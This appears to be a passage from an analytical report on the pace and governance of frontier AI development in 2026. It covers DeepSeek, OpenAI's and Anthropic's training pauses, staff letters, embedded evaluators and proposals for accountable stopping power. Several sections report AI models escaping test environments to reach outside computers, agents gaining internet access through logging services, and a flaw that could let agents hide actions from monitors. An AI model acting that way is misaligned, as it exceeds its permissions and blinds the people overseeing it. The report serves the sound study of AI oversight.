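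Cheap open models could reduce the number of companies that train their own. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost roughly 11 times less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the text users send and 35 times less for the answers, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Analysts speak of a "DeepSeek death zone" for companies that can't beat DeepSeek on quality or price, and shares in two Chinese competitors fell when V4.1-Flash came out.

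### How much Liang decided

Liang put AGI ahead of products, published the model weights and later dictated terms to investors. The view that funders control AGI development fits DeepSeek's first three years well, but Liang was also its founder and manager. In 2026 others supplied about 87% of the money, and nearly all of them got no votes. Tencent reportedly invested 20 billion yuan over the two rounds, as much as Liang invested in the first. If Liang's control came from his funding, Tencent should have some control too.

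The Chinese state's 0.39% stake is an even worse measure of its power. The state can keep out foreign chips and stop staff from travelling. It may also delay DeepSeek's listing, since unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* say regulators have told banks to pause share offerings. The evidence on pace therefore favours the view that markets and states control when AGI is built, although part of it rests on anonymous reports and the length of any delay is unknown.

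Publishing DeepSeek's models has not yet brought Liang into conflict with the Chinese government. The models attract foreign users and give Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips, so the government has had little cause to object. If officials decided that a future model was too valuable to give away, Liang would probably have to keep it closed. He could also choose to do so himself. He has promised investors that DeepSeek will keep developing open models, but they have no votes to enforce that promise.

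## The attempts to slow AI development in 2026

OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models twice in the second half of 2026, for about 25 days in all. Between the two pauses, the heads of several rival companies agreed in public that AI was improving too fast. Most of that year's stoppages came after AI models in training or testing got out of closed environments and reached outside computers without permission.

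Several of the stoppages affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

| When (2026) | Who decided | What set it off | What stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI restored them case by case over several weeks |
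| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | The same attack, and signs that its coming model Astra might reach the highest hacking-risk level in OpenAI's safety policy | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Similar incidents in its own tests | External cybersecurity tests and riskier RL | Several weeks |
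| Disclosed mid-September | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A model in training got limited internet access | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI | The model did not reliably stay within its authority in tests | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Apparently still on hold in mid-November |

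OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the August measures but does not name anyone who decided to stop. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), on 18 November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time.

There is no public sign that any competitor stopped training simply because OpenAI had. Anthropic came closest, but its pause seems to have been a response to incidents in its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of those tests and eventually found four similar incidents.

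### What 25 days amounted to

The pauses were only partial. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after it announced the first pause.

American models lead Chinese ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI had lost all 25 days to the pauses while Chinese companies kept working, that would have used up about an eighth of the lead. The real loss was probably smaller, because much other work continued.

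The new safeguards may take more compute away from research in the long run. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or evaluation, and estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. If the activity and its monitoring together used half of a company's research compute, monitoring would take a sixth of that half, or about 8% of the total, every year.

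### After the restart

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October but did not tell the public until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that, before resuming, it repaired weaknesses and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models.

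To find those weaknesses, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. It had left a few services connected to the internet for tasks such as logging, and the agents got some form of internet access through almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

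METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year, and on 22 October they reported several more weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

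In November OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside customers get it. The company conceded that its new requirements slow releases. These requirements could affect timing more than the two pauses, although outsiders can't yet see by how much.

### A letter without a threat

The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, before OpenAI announced any pause in training. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

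The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan reports that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. Someone who opposed an immediate slowdown could therefore sign. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

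A strike works differently because strikers can harm an employer that refuses their demands. The 700 OpenAI employees who signed the letter of November 2023 threatened to leave, and Microsoft had promised them jobs and computers. The signatories of July 2026 made no threat, so if the government ignored them, they would keep working as before and their employers would lose no research time.

They also faced no opposition at work, since some of their own bosses had signed. Even so, nearly a quarter of them withheld their names, which is a little strange. Some may have worried about publicity or future employers, or doubted that their company's support would last.

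The letter could still help researchers take stronger action later. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge to pause, which requires people at rival companies to know that enough others would join them. The letter has let more than a thousand of them identify one another. But agreeing to ask a government for tools requires much less sacrifice than agreeing to stop work, and many signatories might refuse the pledge.

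### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He said the companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work on stress-testing Anthropic's safety methods, stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

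The resignation got a good deal of press, but nobody has publicly traced a change at Anthropic to it. Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, three days after the first reports about Coxon. The resignation is unlikely to have prompted the essay's promise to let outsiders work permanently inside the company, which probably took longer than three days to prepare. One researcher's departure has very little effect on a large company's output, and a rival may hire the person who leaves, so Coxon mainly withheld his endorsement by resigning.

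Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
2. Companies coordinate on how fast they improve their models.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He expected that a perceived need to stay ahead of China would limit the second, and he called the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

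Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would take the same first step. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing to Meta's own delay of a Muse model. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also preferred good engineering inside each company to a slowdown, with independent evaluators asking questions much as auditors do.

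Grace had asked whether a pause would really fail to happen if Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei decided on one together. In September all four endorsed the idea of slowing down, but no joint pause is known to have followed. This doesn't quite answer her question, because they had only agreed with an essay. The only action any of them promised was to admit inspectors. Antitrust law may have discouraged them from going further without the government's approval.

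The claim that no company can slow down alone combines two ideas, that a company that stops will lose its place at the frontier and that stopping achieves nothing because rivals carry on. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the first idea, at least for stops of a few weeks. They provide little evidence about the second, since OpenAI stopped to repair its own systems and was not trying to slow anyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept both ideas for longer pauses, and think that the capital already committed to data centres will also keep companies from slowing down.

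### Trump's answer and the inspectors

President Trump did not want a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in late September that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It could satisfy a government that only wanted to know more about the companies, but the staff had asked for tools to control the pace of AI development.

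On 15 October, Anthropic began to carry out its promise. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without asking permission. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

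METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Others get more limited information, and those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised an arrangement like METR's, but it's unclear whether any evaluator has started working there. The pilot review by METR and Redwood was earlier and separate.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access is useful. Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator who sees only the model can't check those. Apollo is preparing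 to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument, but the point about timing seems right.

Six METR employees may be too few to assess the risks of Anthropic's AI. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, or 5,000 for each evaluator. The evaluators can use AI to read the records, but then they depend on tools much like the ones they are checking.

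Redactions are another limit. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November estimate of the company's pace. METR had seen that evidence, so its evaluators probably knew much more than they could show, and outsiders had to trust their conclusions.

### Who can say no

The evaluators in Amodei's plan can't stop anything, which Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October, consider the plan's main gap. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend.

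Under their definition of control, identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. These people must also have to answer for failing to act. This is stricter than effective control, meaning the ability to get one's way. Zuckerberg gets his way at Meta, but he would meet their definition only if he had to answer to someone for not stopping a dangerous model.

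They want every company that builds or uses frontier AI, and its investors and regulators, to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person in the organisation has the power to stop a system, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI develops new AI too quickly for people to review the results?

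A proper answer needs a named person, a date, and a number that someone else can measure. It also needs a power to stop, which somebody must have already used or tested in front of independent observers. If nobody has done either, the company should say so.

The main proposal is to record every consequential decision before the company acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, who overrode any warning and whether the decision could still be reversed. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the person responsible but not the objectors, so that junior employees could object without fear.

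The third question leads to a proposal for two published clocks, one for how long a company takes to build a model and one for how long an independent team takes to check it. If a company finishes a model every four months and the team needs six months to check each one, then after two years the company has built six models and the team has checked four. The company could hire a second team, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone has lost control. The proposal's term for this backlog is "review debt". Under the proposal, companies would say in advance how much checking must be complete before the next step. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July.

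OpenAI's statement of 18 August gives enough detail to try the questions on its two-week pause.

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What it did not disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who inside can say no? | The safety, security and research teams get an alert about the most serious warnings, and should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | Who ordered the two-week pause, and who could have overruled that person |
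| Who outside checks? | It intends to involve external organisations | Any outsider who had to agree before training resumed |
| What if AI outruns the checks? | It expects AI models soon to do most security work, including defence against other models | A rule for what people must finish checking before the next large run |

OpenAI supplied numbers and had plainly used its power to stop, but it gave no name and no exact dates for the start and end of the pause, so its response does not count as an answer by the authors' standard. According to the November statement, OpenAI's internal advisory group "may" review such judgements and the foundation's safety committee may oversee them, which still leaves open who decides. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little.

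The test measures whether people have to answer for a decision, not whether the decision was safe. OpenAI failed it but still stopped, while another company could publish a name, a date, a number and a well-rehearsed shutdown drill without ever slowing down. The first step, publication, is deliberately designed so that a company can take it alone without slowing down. Next, a contract would give an outsider the power to halt large training runs and releases. It would take effect only once enough companies had signed, so that none had to stop alone. Legislation would follow.

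The evidence that any of this would work is mostly analogy. The authors list 50 older institutions, from the football referee to the flight recorder, and admit that many of them failed at times and that all of them dealt with something slower than AI. They also expect customers to reward the first company to publish, because a hospital or bank can more easily defend buying from it, but there is little sign of this so far. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

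### How to read the pauses

The pauses of 2026 may show that companies can slow down when they choose. OpenAI stopped its most valuable training without waiting for a law, a treaty or a competitor, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer could be harmed. No investor, supplier or group of employees publicly tried to prevent either decision. This lack of public opposition means the pauses can't show who would have won a conflict, but it suggests that competition leaves managers more room to slow down than they often claim.

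A less flattering interpretation is that AI companies slow down only briefly and only when something has gone wrong. The dates mostly support this, with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as the main exception. OpenAI's pause may have been brief because it could restart once it had isolated its computers and repaired the faults its agents had found, which a determined company can do in days. If it had promised to wait until researchers knew how to keep superintelligent AI under control, nobody could have said when the pause would end. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for doing this suggests that such a pause could last years. Companies have shown that they will accept a pause when they can foresee its end. None has tried an open-ended pause, and Anthropic gave up its general commitment to one in February.

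A third reading is that calls for joint slowing protect the leaders. If one company is six months ahead of another and both stop for a year, the first is still six months ahead when they resume, and it has sold the best model on the market for an extra year. Outside inspection also costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. Zuckerberg, whose company had struggled to catch up, was the one who saw no need for a general slowdown, which fits this reading. Musk's response fits less well, because his company was also behind and he agreed with Amodei at once.

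Self-interest and sincere fear can lead to the same proposal, so the leaders' motives are hard to establish from what they say. The terms they accept would be better evidence. A rule could halt development only above a fixed level of capability, which would let other developers catch up and end the leaders' advantage. If the average gap reported by Epoch AI held, Chinese developers would reach that level about seven months after the Americans had stopped there, and several companies in two rival countries would then have to agree on what came next. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China, so he has reason to oppose such a rule even if he cares nothing for Anthropic's profits.
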